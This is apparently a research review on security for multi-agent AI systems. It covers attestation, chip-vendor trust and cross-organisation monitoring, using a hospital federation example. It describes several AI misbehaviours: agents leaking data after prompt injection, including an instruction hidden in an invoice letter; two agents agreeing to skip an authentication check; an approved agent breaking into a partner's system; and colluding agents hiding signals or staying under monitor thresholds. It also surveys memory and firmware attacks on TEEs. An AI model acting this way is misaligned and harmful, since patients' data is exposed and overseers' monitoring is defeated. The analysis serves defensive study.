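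A robust orchestrator was not enough to prevent leaks. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, data leaked about once every 6 to 16 questions. The weaker database agent rephrased the attacker's instruction, and the orchestrator no longer recognised it as suspicious. Leaks were much rarer when the two models swapped roles. An organisation that secures only the central model may therefore leave an easy way in through the agents that report to it.

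### Orchestrators that ignore contrary evidence

Asking several agents can protect an orchestrator, but only if it acts on what they report. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested newer orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four subagents each. One subagent had a risky goal and the other three served the user. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky advice in an average of 72.0% of cases across 16 systems (range 48% to 100%).

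These percentages seem to describe a narrow set of runs. Mao and colleagues found that a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction in 760 of 27,826 valid runs, or about 3%. In many of the other runs, the orchestrator never obtained the risky response or never received evidence against it.

The orchestrators also relied on unverified labels. When Mao and colleagues swapped the labels showing whether a subagent belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator, the orchestrator obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. Signed certificates would prevent false labels, but an orchestrator could still trust a true label too much. Hiding the labels helped most consistently of the three defences in the study.

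In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in 147 recorded runs. They report that the orchestrator accepted a single subagent's result without a cross-check in 78 of them (53.1%). They call the records production traces, but the runs come from two benchmarks and involved no attacker. One of the benchmarks used a single agent, which had no subagents to trust. In the example they give, the orchestrator planned four searches but ran none of them and answered from memory. The figure is therefore better evidence that language models skip planned checks than that subagents can deceive them.

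Bappy and colleagues also attacked a pipeline of ten agents and report success rates between 61% and 86%. The details need caution because they are inconsistent. They call prompt injection the most effective of their four attacks but report the lowest success rates for it. They also report 1,080 attack runs, although their description of the tests implies 720.

### What a policy engine would change

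A policy engine applies fixed rules and does not weigh arguments, so none of these percentages predicts how often an attacker would get past one. In MADBench, Liu and colleagues scored each run by comparing the system's actions with a list of actions the task authorised. An enforcement point with the same list would have refused the payment of 98.70 and the unnecessary files, whatever the five agents had agreed. It would not have stopped a wrong answer, because giving one requires no forbidden action.

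Somebody has to write the list before the task begins, which can be difficult. The researchers could do it because they had designed the tasks. A hospital might be able to write one for moving an appointment, but a list for resolving a disputed invoice would have to allow for steps that nobody can fully predict, and a broad list leaves room for misuse.

OMNI-LEAK shows how data can leak when the rules cover too little. The access control kept an unprivileged user from reaching the private table, as intended, but no rule restricted where the data could go after a privileged user's agent had read it. Limiting the email agent to approved recipients would have stopped the leak to the attacker's address without improving the models. Stopping the attack that copied data into the public table would have required a separate rule.

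The experiments provide little evidence for choosing between central and federated control planes. Their attackers manipulated language models but did not steal a signing key, alter a policy or take over a decision point, and no experiment compared one authority with several. The breaches at Microsoft and DigiNotar are better evidence on those questions, although they are only a few cases and none involved a fleet of agents.

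### How far one compromise reaches

If an attacker in the hospital example steals one agent's private key or hijacks its language model, the attacker can do whatever that agent is allowed to do until somebody stops the attack. The arrangement of authorities makes little difference in that case, but it matters much more if the attacker steals a CA's signing key.

The next table compares theft of the contractor's key with theft of the billing company's key in two federations, one with pooled keys and one with name constraints. It assumes that each CA has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year and that all the decision points still work properly.

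| | Central authority | Federation with pooled keys | Federation with name constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing agents the thief can impersonate | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Access to the hospital's records | Whatever any agent may read | Whatever any agent may read | Whatever billing agents may read |
| Yearly chance that someone can impersonate hospital agents | 1% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Expected number of agents exposed per year | 3 | 8.9 | 3 |
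| Genuine agents that stop when others reject the stolen key | 300 | 100 | 100 |

As in the earlier example with eight members, pooled keys make the federation riskier than a central authority, and name constraints remove the extra risk. The pooled federation's only advantage in the table is that the other members can reject one key and keep working.

The first column is too favourable because the contractor also runs the decision point. An intruder who controls that decision point can approve any request in the fleet, whereas in a federation the hospital's own decision point covers only the hospital's records.

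The last column holds only if every enforcement point checks the constraint. Microsoft intended to keep consumer keys apart from enterprise accounts, and one customer's directory apart from another's. In each case a missing check removed the separation without causing a visible fault. The three organisations could test for this with little effort by presenting one another with certificates from the wrong CA and confirming that every service refuses them. They would have to repeat the test after each software update, on old interfaces as well as new ones.

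Name constraints also do not stop the thief from inventing billing agents. If the hospital limits each billing agent to ten records an hour, a thief with the billing company's CA key could create 1,000 agents and read 10,000 records an hour without exceeding that limit. The hospital therefore needs a limit for the billing company as a whole, or its own list of approved billing agents that the CA's signature alone cannot extend. With a company-wide limit of 50 records an hour, the thief could read at most 1,200 a day.

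## Whether attestation across hosts moves the single point of failure to the chip vendor

If someone steals the billing company's CA key, name constraints contain the damage because the hospital has a different CA. The partners have no such protection against a chip manufacturer, because they all rely on keys certified by Intel, AMD or Nvidia when they check one another's hosts by remote attestation. A critic can object that federated attestation only moves the single point of failure from a contractor whom the partners could audit to a manufacturer whose chips they cannot inspect.

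Designs that otherwise avoid a central authority also depend on the chip vendor. Zheng and Arden's enclaves need no third party except the hardware manufacturer to recognise one another. Ruan divides power among three branches but bases every attestation on a hardware root of trust. A TEE protects customers from the cloud provider, but they still rely on the processor's maker for the chip's security, as *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains.

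The harm from a failure at the manufacturer depends on how heavily others rely on a passing report. If the hospital requires both a certificate from the billing company's CA and a passing report, an intruder who can forge reports still needs the certificate, so the hospital is no worse off than before it adopted attestation. But if a credential service signs a certificate for any host whose report passes, a forged report is enough by itself. A failure also does more harm to a hospital that moved its records to rented machines only because a TEE would protect them.

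### From the manufacturer's root key to a signed report

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the chain of keys behind AMD's SEV-SNP reports.

1. Each processor holds its own secret root seed in fuses on the chip.
2. When the machine starts, code built into the chip hashes the seed repeatedly and passes the result to the firmware. The number of hashes depends on the firmware's security version.
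3. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) comes from that result, and AMD's security processor signs attestation reports with it.
4. The verifier fetches the certificate for this key from AMD's Key Distribution Service and checks that the signatures lead back to AMD's root key.

The repeated hashing should let a verifier refuse old firmware. In simplified form, firmware version *v* receives

seed(*v*) = H^(255 − *v*)(root)

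where H^*n* means applying the hash function *n* times. Version 20 gets the root seed hashed 235 times, and version 21 gets it hashed 234 times. Version 21 can compute version 20's value with one more hash, but an intruder who breaks into version 20 would have to reverse the hash function to get version 21's. Anyone who has the root seed can compute the value for every version.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes five certificates in Nvidia's attestation chain. Nvidia signs its own root certificate, and below it are a model certificate and a provisioner certificate. Nvidia's provisioning authority signs a device identity certificate for the key fused into each GPU. That key signs the attestation certificate, which the verifier uses to check the GPU's report.

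*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the relying party checks an Intel TDX report and an Nvidia report together for a host with a GPU. Intel offers a service that verifies the processor's evidence and sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service. A check through Intel's service fails if either company's service is down.

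| Part of the chain | Who shares it | What its failure allows |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's seed or signing key | One chip | Forged reports in that chip's name |
| Built-in code and firmware | Every chip of a generation, sometimes of several | The same attack on each of them |
| The manufacturer's root key | Every chip from that manufacturer | Certificates for chips that do not exist |
| The manufacturer's online service | Every verifier that uses it | An outage of new checks |

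No one obtained a manufacturer's root key in any of the attacks described below. But a key from one chip can be enough to deceive a whole fleet. If the hospital accepts any genuine AMD processor, a thief with one chip's key can invent 1,000 hosts and forge a passing report for each. Pooled CA keys have the same weakness. A list of approved chips limits it, much as a name constraint limits a CA.

### Attacks through the memory

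A processor with a TEE encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. On current server processors, encrypting the same data at the same address with the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, call this deterministic encryption a step back from Intel's earlier SGX for PCs, which protected 512 megabytes of memory, compared with 1 terabyte on current server processors.

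The next table lists four attacks on memory and two on AMD's firmware.

| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Attestation keys | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Altered memory modules, in some cases by software alone | No extraction reported | AMD mitigated some aspects |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical | Exposed on SGX; false reports on SEV-SNP | Intel: out of scope |
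| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Physical | SGX key extracted | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical | Intel key extracted | Both: out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Software control of the host | Reports forged; no extraction reported | AMD issued updates |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Software control of the host and its firmware | Root seed extracted | AMD: no further action needed |

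The cost of attacking attestation hardware offers little protection. The equipment for BadRAM cost $10, according to SecurityWeek, and KU Leuven puts the device for Battering RAM at less than 50 euros. Battering RAM lets an attacker read and write SGX's protected memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP, according to Keysight (2025). WireTap needs less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Intel acknowledges that an attacker can use Battering RAM or WireTap against SGX attestation keys.

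TEE.fail extended the threat to newer machines, also with equipment costing under $1,000, which earlier researchers had estimated at about $170,000. Both SGX and TDX depend on one Intel-signed enclave that certifies the keys for attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted that enclave's key from machines that Intel rated fully up to date. They could then sign any report without running a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts a demonstration in which they forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements and it still received Intel's highest rating.

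The same forgery defeated GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran the workload without any protection. They did not need to compromise Nvidia's root key, because the confidential virtual machine is supposed to check the GPU and they had faked the virtual machine.

TEE.fail's result on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. The researchers recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, which breaks confidentiality but is not the same as extracting the processor's own attestation key. Unmitigated Risk lists TEE.fail as having extracted attestation keys from both makers' hardware, which goes further than the researchers' own summary.

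### Attacks through AMD's firmware

The 2026 attacks on AMD are more awkward for the vendor because they don't require physical access to the machine. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host can misdirect traffic inside the processor during startup, so that AMD's security processor sets up the protections incorrectly. The host can then read and write the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%. Another attack, *BreakFAST* (2026), makes the same security processor write on the attacker's behalf.

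Shen and Qin went further and extracted the root seed itself from EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. In their software-only attack, MilanLaunchy runs unauthorised code on the security processor, and BadFuse uses that access to recover the seed. With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

Some flaws also span processor generations. In October 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw that let a host administrator damage the integrity of SEV-SNP memory. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists affected processors from three successive generations (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). Three partners who bought their AMD servers in different years could all have been vulnerable at once.

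### Is physical access a fair exclusion?

Intel and AMD reply that they do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks. Intel cites its 2021 publication on the limits of its memory encryption and does not plan to issue a vulnerability record for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel takes the same position on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors in a later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also plans no mitigation, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

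The exclusion is reasonable for a hospital that rents machines from a large cloud provider with guarded data centres. An intruder who gets past the guards can do a great deal of damage without attacking a processor. But many customers buy TEEs so that they need not trust the operator, and the exclusion means they still have to. In the federation, the billing company runs its own hosts, and its staff are among the people the hospital wanted to check through attestation.

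An outsider may not need to enter a partner's building either. If the hospital accepts every genuine Intel processor, a thief can extract a key from a second-hand server and use it to sign attestation reports for a machine anywhere. A thief who had also stolen a billing agent's credential could then pass both the attestation and credential checks. The WireTap paper recommends that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes. The hospital's federation already has a fixed membership, but this helps only if its verifiers also check whose chip signed the report.

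Physical access also undermines the earlier defence against relayed reports, because an attacker who recovers a healthy host's private key from memory can use that host's report for a connection to another machine.

For Fabricked, the exclusion does not apply. SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from a malicious host, and Fabricked needs only a malicious host.

### Updating firmware and refusing old versions

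Updates work well when the flaw is in code that the vendor can replace. For example, a flaw in how AMD's processors checked the signature on microcode, the processor's low-level instructions, could let a host administrator load malicious microcode. AMD issued a fix, and a confidential virtual machine can confirm through the attestation report that it is installed. The hospital could therefore refuse every machine without the fix and would not have to rely on the billing company's assurances.

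A vendor may fix a flaw that it places outside its threat model, as AMD does in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. AMD released the fix for its EPYC 9005 processors on 10 November 2025 and for the older EPYC 7003 on 2 December. A hospital that had required the fix from 10 November would have refused its partners' older machines for at least 22 days.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption engine in existing processors through microcode, so no update can repair the encryption that TEE.fail exploits. Intel offers an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that adds protection against methods like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. That mode would not stop TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic. Refusing outdated machines would not have stopped it either, because the extracted keys came from machines with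 the best possible rating.

The dispute over Milan is the hardest test of this reply. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. AMD told Shen and Qin that BadFuse needed no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy. That answer holds only if the attacker has to leave the modern firmware in place. Under SEV-SNP's threat model the attacker can downgrade it, and the chip's built-in code, which nobody can change after manufacture, does not prevent this. The attacker can install the old version, extract the seed and compute the key for the newest version. Even if the hospital requires the newest firmware, the attacker can forge a report that shows it.

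Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, so their result doesn't show that later generations have the same fault. A hospital with partners on Milan could refuse that generation altogether, or accept only named machines whose operators it trusts. It could also wait for AMD to revoke stolen keys, but somebody has to discover each theft first.

### Proving who holds the machine

If physical security matters, a host can prove who owns it as well as what it runs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) does this with the organisation's own certificates. Intel, AMD and Arm all give each processor a unique identifier, which Sakurai calls the Chip ID.

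1. The billing company reads the Chip ID of each of its hosts from evidence that it has checked against the manufacturer's root.
2. Its own CA signs a certificate containing that Chip ID.
3. When a billing host presents an attestation report, the hospital verifies it as usual. It then checks that the Chip ID behind the report matches one in the billing company's certificates.

A key from a second-hand server now fails the check because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to that server's Chip ID, which the billing company never signed. The hospital compares Chip IDs instead of attestation keys because the keys change with every firmware update. If the billing company sells a host or suspects a break-in, it can revoke the certificate it signed for that host's Chip ID without waiting for the manufacturer.

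The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's prototype. This increased the time to verify a TDX report locally by 36% and the time for a remote service to verify an SGX report by 4.5%. These tests measured speed and did not include an attack. Sakurai tested the Arm version in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

Several other schemes do something similar. Sakurai's comparison of them is useful, though it comes from the designer of a competing scheme.

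| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation, according to Sakurai |
|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Only SEV-SNP, and not clearly open to other organisations |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Only SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | About 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report, and attacks specific to TPMs |
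| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations with a joint registry | Costly registration and a majority vote for each addition |

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) presents the third of these designs. The Alliance's registry comes closest to dividing authority, because no single organisation can add a machine to it. Alliance members may witness a machine's location in person, which is stronger evidence than an owner's signature.

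An owner's certificate shows that the billing company claims the machine, but the hospital still has to trust that the machine is physically secure. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, so a dishonest technician at the billing company remains a threat. A stolen manufacturer's root key would also defeat the scheme, because the thief could certify a false key under a Chip ID that the billing company has already approved. Within those limits, the scheme is well worth its 5 milliseconds, because it reduces the set of chips whose keys could be used to deceive the hospital from every genuine chip on the market to the few that its partners own.

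### Mixing hardware roots

A verifier could also require evidence from two roots of trust, so that a failure by one manufacturer is not enough to defeat attestation. *CCxTrust* (2024) combines independent measurements from a TEE and a TPM in one report. Its prototype runs on SEV-SNP. Phala documents a similar arrangement on Google's cloud. Intel's hardware attests to the firmware and later measurements, while a software TPM with certificates from Google attests to the bootloader and kernel.

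A second root of trust protects against a failure of the first only where both cover the same fact. If both measure the kernel, an attacker must forge both reports to hide an altered kernel. Forging either report may be enough when one root covers the processor and the other the GPU, as in the host that TEE.fail attacked. An IETF draft would let a relying party check that the evidence for the processor, the virtual machine and the GPU belongs together. This may not help against a forged processor report, since the forger could make it refer to a borrowed GPU report.

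A more radical proposal is to store no key on the chip. A physical unclonable function is a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations give each chip its own response to a signal, so the chip can regenerate a secret when it needs one. An attack like BadFuse, which recovers a seed from fuses, would have no stored seed to recover. But whoever records a chip's responses when it is new becomes a trust anchor, and an attacker may still capture the secret once the chip copies it into memory.

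*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies a related idea to GPUs. Its method identifies an individual GPU from the timing of its memory and adds evidence of where the machine is, with no vendor key or special hardware. This could help the hospital notice a substituted GPU, but it would not replace the manufacturer's attestation, because recognising a GPU doesn't reveal what firmware it runs.

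### Two of three with a shared cause

The danger of a shared manufacturer is easiest to see in the two-of-three rule. With an independent 2% risk for each authority, the yearly chance of forged approvals was about 0.12%. Now suppose that 10% of each authority's risk comes from a cause that compromises all three together, such as a flaw in the processor they all use. The shared risk is then *c* = 0.002, and each authority has a separate risk of *q* = 0.018. The chance that at least two fail is

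*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³) = 0.00296

or about 0.30%. The total risk is two and a half times as high, although each authority is about as secure as before. The shared cause accounts for about two thirds of it.

| Share of each authority's risk that is common to all | Two of three required | All three required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 0.0008% |
| 5% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
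| 25% | 0.57% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 1.03% | 1.00% |

Adding signers does little to reduce the risk that one flaw compromises all of them. If such a flaw accounts for 10% of each authority's 2% risk of compromise, even requiring signatures from all 20 of 20 authorities would leave a risk of 0.2%. The 10% is invented, and the true share is hard to estimate because, even if every processor has the flaw, an attacker may not exploit all of them before the vendor responds. At 10%, requiring two of three signatures still leaves a risk of 0.30%, nearly seven times lower than a single authority's 2%.

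Moving the authorities to different hardware brings the total risk back down to 0.12%, but only if all three use different chip vendors. If the hospital and the insurer stay on AMD and only the billing company moves to Intel, a flaw in AMD's processors still gives the attacker the two signatures the rule requires, and the total risk stays at about 0.30%.

That is difficult while most server TEEs come from Intel and AMD. TEE.fail also worked against both, because both encrypt memory deterministically, so TEEs from different vendors can still be broken by the same attack. The third authority could instead keep its share of the signing key in a dedicated signing device that doesn't rely on encrypted server memory.

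## Whether attestation says anything about how an agent will behave

If every chip is sound and every attestation report the hospital receives is true, the hospital knows which code, model and system prompt the billing company loaded. But an agent's behavior also depends on what it reads afterwards.

Billing agent 17, for example, passes attestation at 10:00 with approved hashes for all three. At 10:05 it opens a letter about the disputed invoice, in which someone has hidden an instruction to request the records of 30 other patients and attach them to the reply, and the agent obeys. If the hospital attests the host again at 10:10, it gets the same hashes, because the letter is data and changed none of the measured files. Nguyen and Husain treat instructions hidden in data as a separate problem from attestation, and their defences left the containment rate for prompt injection almost unchanged.

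The hospital could also ask for a hash of everything the agent reads, as Omega provides for each request. That would help an investigator work out afterwards which letter misled the agent. But the hospital could refuse the letter in advance only if somebody recognised it as harmful.

Kurtz and Krawiecka attribute the gap to how agents reach decisions. Attesting a program amounts to attesting its behaviour if the code is fixed and its execution path is deterministic, but an agent's path emerges from reasoning that nobody can fully specify beforehand. Randomness is probably the smaller part of the difficulty, since a model that always gave the same answer to the same text would still follow the instructions in the same letter every time. The larger part is that nobody has a practical way to work out what a large language model will do with every possible input, as engineers sometimes can for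 ordinary code.

In *Cerisier* (2026), a formal method for reasoning about attestation, a valid report establishes which program is running, and the client must then verify that program before it can conclude anything about the program's messages. An engineer might prove, for example, that a short program for adding up invoices never opens a network connection. The hospital can establish which language model is running inside billing agent 17, but it can't verify the model in this way.

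### New tools, hosted models and unsafe approvals

An agent can also change between the check and the moment the hospital relies on the result. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent in a TEE can silently acquire new tools. If a scheduling agent passes attestation at 9:00 and connects to an email service at 9:20, the hospital's report doesn't cover its new ability to send email. The agent's saved notes can likewise change how it behaves in later sessions. Checking more often helps only if the measurement includes the tools and the notes.

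Many agents send each prompt to a model on a provider's server, so the billing company can measure its own program but not the model that makes the decisions. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* says that models reached this way usually run without a TEE. Even an organisation that runs its own model may not measure the model file. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that doing so takes extra engineering. Linux can already measure files, so this part of the problem is solvable.

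For hosted models, the caller has weaker checks. Its software can accept only the provider's known certificate, which shows that it reached the genuine service but not which model answered. An auditor can also replay recorded requests on the declared model and compare the outputs. If an operator secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the auditor has to distinguish a different model from the ordinary variation between runs. An auditor who can reach the model only through the same provider may be replaying the requests on the same cheaper model.

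A provider could instead prove cryptographically that a particular model computed a particular output, without special hardware. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider such proofs too computationally demanding to be practical compared with TEEs. Even a proof that took little computation would establish only which model answered, and the approved model would still have obeyed the letter.

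Software can also match its approved hash and still be unsafe. Suppose the billing company approves an agent that tries to break into a partner's system whenever the partner refuses it a record. Nobody has hidden an instruction in a letter, and the software is unaltered, so the agent would pass attestation before and after an attempted break-in.

### Asking a trusted program to check the agent

Researchers recognised long before language models that a hash is a poor guide to behaviour. In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed that a host attest that it is running a trusted virtual machine, meaning a program that runs other programs, as Java's does. The virtual machine would examine the program it was running and report its properties. A verifier could then check whether the program kept to a permitted interface, and would not need to recognise its hash.

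This works because software can analyse the types and structure of Java-style code. A language model's weights have no comparable structure that software could check for a rule such as "never disclose a record to a stranger". But a trusted program can check the agent's inputs and outputs, as in Jin and colleagues' design.

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail, a filter for an agent's messages or tool calls, inside a wrapper program and starts it in a TEE.
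2. The TEE measures the wrapper and the guardrail. The developer then loads the agent, which stays private and unmeasured.
3. The wrapper passes every request, response and tool call through the guardrail.
4. The TEE signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the request and response. The user compares the measurement with that of the published code.

The user learns that this guardrail ran for this response, and the developer doesn't have to reveal the agent's prompts. Jin and colleagues tried the design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using AWS's version of a TEE. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification caught every change. Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than without the TEE. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the agent.

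An agent can give a bad response even when the proof is valid. One guardrail in the tests, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also study the published guardrail to find a way past it, and an agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass it. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code, and warn against advertising the result as proof of safety. Their tests also sent all model calls to outside services, so the attestation report covered the code that called Llama Guard but not the copy of Llama Guard that answered.

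In the hospital example, the billing company could use this design to prove that a filter allowed only one patient's record per invoice. That rule would have stopped the request for 30 others. It would not help if the letter made the agent request one wrong record, because deciding whether a record is relevant to a dispute takes judgement.

### Certifying a property

Sadeghi and Stüble (2004) observe in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that a verifier usually cares about what a platform does, not which files it runs. In their scheme, a trusted party certifies that certain configurations have a property, and the host proves that it runs one of them. The hospital could then require the property "keeps patients' data separate" without tracking the hash of every software version, and the billing company would not have to disclose its exact software.

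*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how this could work for an agent with private code. An auditor inspects the code and ties the audit to its hash, and attestation shows that the running agent has the same hash. Both are necessary because a proof that a program is safe doesn't show that the agent on the other end of the connection is running it.

The auditor, too, could be careless or corrupt. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that attesters publish evidence others can check, such as the signed transcript of a public benchmark run and the random seed used. Anyone who reruns the test can expose a fabricated result. A caller that trusts no attester can still test agents itself, although this is slower and more expensive.

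This deals well with a dishonest auditor, but even an honest test covers only a sample of situations, so a certified property of a language model is closer to a test score than to a guarantee. If billing agent 17 resists all 1,000 attacks in a benchmark, it could still obey as many as 0.3% of similar attacks, or about 30 in every 10,000, at 95% confidence. An attacker can also write letters unlike any in the benchmark and keep trying until one works, so their success rate could be higher than 0.3%.

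### Recording the path of execution

An attacker who exploits a memory error can make approved code run in the wrong order without changing any of it. *C-FLAT* (2016), by Abera, Asokan and colleagues, addresses this with control-flow attestation. The device adds each block of instructions it enters to a running hash, much as a TPM adds measurements to a register. It then signs the final hash, and the verifier compares that hash with the ones that permitted paths produce. The researchers demonstrated the method on syringe pump software, where an extra pass through a loop could change the dose.

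The method is of little use inside a language model, because the model performs largely the same arithmetic whatever its input means. A record of that arithmetic would not distinguish an agent obeying the letter from one merely reading it. Recording the agent's sequence of actions is more useful. *Proof of Execution* (2026) accepts that an attacker can corrupt the planning model, and aims to prevent a corrupted planner from producing a valid attestation for actions outside its authorised boundary. It combines the authorisation, the effect of each action and a sealed history in one record. AEGIS's behavioural profiles apply a similar idea to files, network connections and tools.

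Such a record could prove that billing agent 17 used only permitted tools in a permitted order. But reading a patient's file and then replying to the billing company is the same sequence whether the agent opened the right patient's file or the wrong one. C-FLAT has a similar limit, since it can miss an attack that changes a value in memory without changing the program's execution path.

### Attesting what an agent is able to do

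In April 2026, Kurtz and Krawiecka called for capability attestation, which would cover the tools an agent can invoke, the kinds of data it may read and the constraints on its behaviour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses "attestation" broadly, for any checkable claim about an agent's model version, permissions or guardrails. An issuer can sign such claims and attach them to the agent's identity. Checking the signature confirms who made the claims, but not that the running agent has only the tools they list.

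Kurtz and Krawiecka outline a stronger version, which they describe as speculative. The operator fixes the agent's tools when a session starts and includes them in the TEE's measurement. The report would then prove that nobody had altered the tools since an approved party signed them, and that the agent had no others during that session. Under this version, the scheduling agent could not have acquired email partway through its session, as it did at 9:20. The arrangement would be less flexible, since an agent that needed another tool would have to start a new session.

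Approved tools may still be harmful together. A tool that reads records and a tool that sends email are both reasonable, but an agent with both can send records out of the hospital. Ten tools make 1,013 combinations of two or more, too many for a person to review individually. Kurtz and Krawiecka therefore suggest scoring the risk of the combination separately. Attestation also can't show that a tool suits the task or that its approved code has no flaws.

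Whichever kind of attestation the hospital chooses, ordinary software has to enforce it. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed to skip one of the two checks, contrary to their instructions.

### Whether coordinated misconduct is visible only from a centre

All these methods judge one agent or host at a time, so two approved agents could evade them by splitting a theft into halves that each look harmless. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an individual agent cannot detect collusion because it has access only to its own part of a conversation. It recommends a separate layer of monitors with access to the whole conversation.

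Two experiments support the need to monitor more than one part of an attack at a time. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026), monitors that examined one piece of an attack at a time worked if the pieces contained visible signs of it. When every piece looked benign, they did no better than chance, while a monitor that compared the pieces succeeded. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), standard monitors mostly missed a cyber-attack spread over several user accounts, and a monitor that kept a record of activity across accounts did better.

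Like the AEGIS test of correlation between agents, both experiments show that somebody has to combine the evidence, but not that a central authority has to do it.

Even a monitor with access to everything can fail, because colluding agents can hide signals in messages that look ordinary, and a detector trained on one code may not recognise another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes detectors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. These detectors separated colluding agents from honest ones perfectly on familiar schemes but much less well on unfamiliar ones.

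Honest cooperation can also resemble collusion, as it did in Nguyen and Husain's tests. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) evaluates monitors on groups designed to confuse them, including agents that coordinate honestly in private and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. The monitors receive every agent's messages and activations. The insurer and the billing company would be unlikely to share that much, and they could not share activations from a hosted model whose provider withholds them.

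### What hosts could exchange instead

Suppose two hijacked agents steal 40 records through a shared folder, as in the earlier example, but one belongs to the hospital and the other to the insurer. Each organisation could keep a short list of transfers with the time, size and file name. The hospital's list would show a two-megabyte file written to the folder at 10:02. The insurer's would show the same file read at 10:04 and two megabytes sent to an unfamiliar address at 10:05. If they exchanged lists, either organisation could connect the events without a central service.

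This arrangement is better for privacy, because a central monitor would hold detailed logs from all three organisations. The summaries can still leak private information. If the hospital replaced patient numbers with their hashes, the insurer could hash all ten million possible numbers and look for matches. Cryptographic methods can find the entries that two lists share while revealing little about the rest, but they take more computation and still disclose the matches.

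A central monitor with full logs has more complete information than one that relies on summaries from each organisation. Suppose each organisation lists only agents that read more than 20 records an hour. Three cooperating agents, one at each organisation, could each read 15 records an hour, 45 in total, without appearing on any list. Reporting every agent's total would expose them, but as the organisations add detail, their summaries come closer to full logs. A central monitor can also search its logs later for a pattern that nobody had thought to include in a summary.

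Both designs are vulnerable to hosts that supply false records. An intruder who controls the insurer's host can falsify the list even if separate software writes it to prevent a hijacked agent from doing so. If the intruder left out the reading of the shared file, the hospital might notice if its own system had logged the access. The hospital could not notice a missing transmission to the outside address, because only the insurer would have recorded it. A central monitor that relied on the insurer's host for the same information would miss it too. Attestation can show that the insurer loaded the approved monitoring software, which makes falsifying the list harder under either design.

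### Tests of distributed detection

The closest test of shared summaries used network traffic rather than AI agents. In *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators*, Röder, Babu and Schleif (2026) simulated ten organisations that each saw only parts of several attack campaigns. Each organisation trained a small model on its own traffic and sent only the changes in the model's parameters to a server. The server grouped organisations with similar changes, on the assumption that they were facing the same attackers.

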